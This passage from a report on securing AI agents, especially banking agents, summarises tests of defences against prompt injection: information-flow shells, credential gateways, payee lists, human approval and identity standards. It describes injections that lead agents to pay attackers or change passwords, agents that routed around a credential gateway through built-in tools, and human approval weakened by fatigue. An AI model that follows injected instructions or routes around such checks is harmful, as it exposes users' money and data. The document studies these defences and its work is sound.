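Prudentia avoids some of these interruptions by having the user vouch for a whole document. If an email lists ten bills, the user can approve the email once instead of each payment separately. But if the email contains an injection that the user overlooks, the rules will treat the injection as trusted too.

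Prudentia also stopped every attack in a test on simulated websites, where injections diverted ordinary agents in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases. It never asked for approval. However, the agents only had to post a comment or vote for a post, which they could do without reading what strangers had written.

*Flowsh*, published in November 2026, tests GPT-6.2 Sol, a current model, on tasks in which the agent has to read strangers' text. Kim and colleagues built a shell (a tool through which an agent runs text commands) that tracks which files and websites each command reads. The shell checks changes to files before applying them and web requests before sending them. The tests included 17 office tasks, such as managing email and calendars. For the attacks, the researchers assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controls everything the model writes as soon as it reads an injection.

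| Set-up | Tasks completed with approvals | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed without approvals | Attacks that succeeded without approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything allowed | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 100% |
| Commonly used sites only | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0% |

With approvals, Flowsh completed almost as many tasks as the set-up that allowed everything, and needed less than a fifth as many approvals. Each command took between 0.4 and 1 second, compared with less than 0.1 second without the tracking, a delay few users would notice.

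The overall figures are too optimistic for a bank customer, because an agent that reads bank transactions and then has to send something out is doing a harder kind of task, one that combines private data with untrusted text. On such tasks, Flowsh completed only 6 of 27 runs without approvals and 21 with them, averaging about 2.5 approvals each. It completed all 24 runs of the other tasks either way.

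### Tokens, hidden credentials and approved destinations

Some limits work outside the model, where the agent connects to another service. For example, a short-lived token stops working after a set time, so a thief who copies it can use it only until then. Tokens that expired within an hour might have prevented much of the Drift theft, which went on for days, unless the thieves could also steal whatever the software used to renew them. Short lifetimes do little against prompt injection, because an agent always holds a valid token while it works. None of the experiments described here measured how much short lifetimes help.

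An agent can also work without holding any credentials. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes storing passwords and keys in a gateway, a separate server between the agent and its tools. The agent refers to each credential by a placeholder name, and the gateway inserts the real one only after authorising the call. Malware that copied the agent's files, as happened to one OpenClaw user, would then find no long-lived credentials for the services it reaches through the gateway. Kodathala did not test this way of handling credentials separately, and it does not protect bank data in the model's context.

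A gateway helps only if the agent has no way around it. In trials with two agent systems, Kodathala left the agents' built-in tools for commands, files and the web switched on. The model used those tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. Installing a gateway therefore adds very little protection unless the owner also disables those tools.

Kodathala tested a gateway with a list of approved payees in AgentDojo's bank, using Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The gateway blocked all seven of the models' harmful calls, including payments to the attacker and two password changes. But no attack had fully succeeded even without the gateway, so the test could show little benefit. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% because the gateway blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee. These figures are rough because the test used only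 20 pairs of task and attack.

In the same test, Fable 5 without the gateway resisted every attack but completed none of the user's tasks while under attack. This is another reason to measure usefulness, since an attacker who could not steal anything from such an agent could still stop it from paying the user's rent.

A list of approved payees protects money, but to protect data the owner would also need lists of approved email recipients and websites. A list of websites can fail in the ways that Salesforce and Microsoft discovered. In the Flowsh tests, restricting the agent to commonly used sites still let 7.7% of attacks succeed and stopped the agent from completing almost a quarter of its tasks.

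### Human approval and fatigue

Many of these designs pass the hardest decisions to a person. The tests of Flowsh and Prudentia assumed that this person would approve every legitimate action and stop every harmful one. Their results with approvals therefore show what the software contributes if the person makes no mistakes.

Asking users to approve an agent's actions probably does not protect them reliably. Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. The approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests may deserve approval. The declining attention is more worrying, because an attacker's request might come after many legitimate ones.

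Showing users fewer approval requests should help them catch attacks. In 39 of 45 attacks on Flowsh, the first request the user would have seen was the harmful one. With everything else allowed, an approver faced about four requests on average before stopping the attack. Flowsh also shows which protected files a command would change and where it would send data. However, the researchers simulated the approver, so the tests do not show that real people would make better decisions.

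In Progent's tests, automatically approving every looser list, as a careless user might, let 1.0% of attacks through, compared with none under human review. The rate stayed low because Progent's first list already blocks most attacks. An agent that relied on approval alone would let many more through.

Software can ensure that someone confirmed an action, but not that they read what they were approving. Yin tested a gate that allowed a risky action only if the platform had recorded a confirmation, and ignored any text claiming that the user had agreed. The model proposed a risky action in about half of the test cases, and the gate stopped every attack. Combined with checks on each payment's details, the gate reduced the attack success rate in AgentDojo's bank from 4.3% to 0.5%, while the share of completed tasks fell by 6.9 percentage points to 79.7%.

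### What Poppy could and could not solve

Meta and Sierra are developing Poppy, a standard meant to replace guesswork about who is signing in. According to Hong, it deals with identification, customer consent and the exchanges between an agent and a company, whether the task is buying a sweater or applying for a mortgage. Hong does not mention a security test in the October 2026 article.

The Poppy standard could help banks that adopt it distinguish a customer's agent from a thief with a stolen password. It might also let them give agents fewer rights than customers. But agents would have to choose to use it. A thief's software could ignore it and sign in as the customer, so banks would still have to detect agents that don't identify themselves.

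Identifying the agent also does not show who wrote the instruction. Kodathala's gateway goes further and requires a cryptographic signature on each message from the user. This would have stopped the researcher who took the display name of Ash's owner. Yet Kodathala acknowledges that the signature does not by itself constrain an injection that acts with the user's authority. If a customer signs a request to summarise the week's email and one of the emails contains an injection, both the signature and the agent's identity are still valid. Only a limit on what the agent may do next, such as a list of permitted recipients, would protect the customer.

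### Which causes of loss the tests cover

The table matches each protection to the four causes of loss. "Untested" means the protection might help, but none of these experiments tested whether it does, although others may have. "No" means the protection does not address the cause.

| Protection | Attacker steers the agent | Oversharing | Misconfiguration | Stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
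| Filters and prompts | Tested, weak against adaptive attackers | Untested | No | No |
| CaMeL | Tested, strong but restrictive | Untested | Untested | No |
| Progent | Tested, strong | Untested | Untested | No |
| Information-flow control | Tested, strong but needs approvals | Untested | Untested | No |
| Short-lived tokens | No | No | Untested | Untested |
| Credentials hidden from the model | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
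| Approved destinations | Tested on few cases | Untested | Untested | No |
| Human approval | Tested with careful or simulated reviewers | Untested | Untested | No |
| Limits on the length of a run | Untested | Untested | No | No |
| Poppy | No | No | No | Untested |

The confidentiality rule could prevent some oversharing, but the tests of Flowsh and Prudentia did not enforce it when the agent had read only trusted material, so they would not have blocked the bank statement attached to a hotel booking by mistake. A stricter rule would block it but require more approvals, which the published completion rates do not account for.

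Jha and colleagues also consider it unclear whether existing defences would prevent the unsafe behaviour they saw after ordinary errors, because those defences were designed to stop attackers. A permission list might have kept an agent from searching unrelated folders. The agent that exposed an OpenAI API key needed only a handful of steps, so a limit on run length strict enough to stop it would also have stopped many ordinary tasks.

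The most direct protection against misconfiguration is to check the settings before the agent starts. Kodathala's software includes such a check, which scans an agent's configuration files and reports a failure if the built-in tools that could bypass the gateway are still switched on. This check looks only for that mistake, so it would not warn an OpenClaw owner that the control panel is open to the internet.
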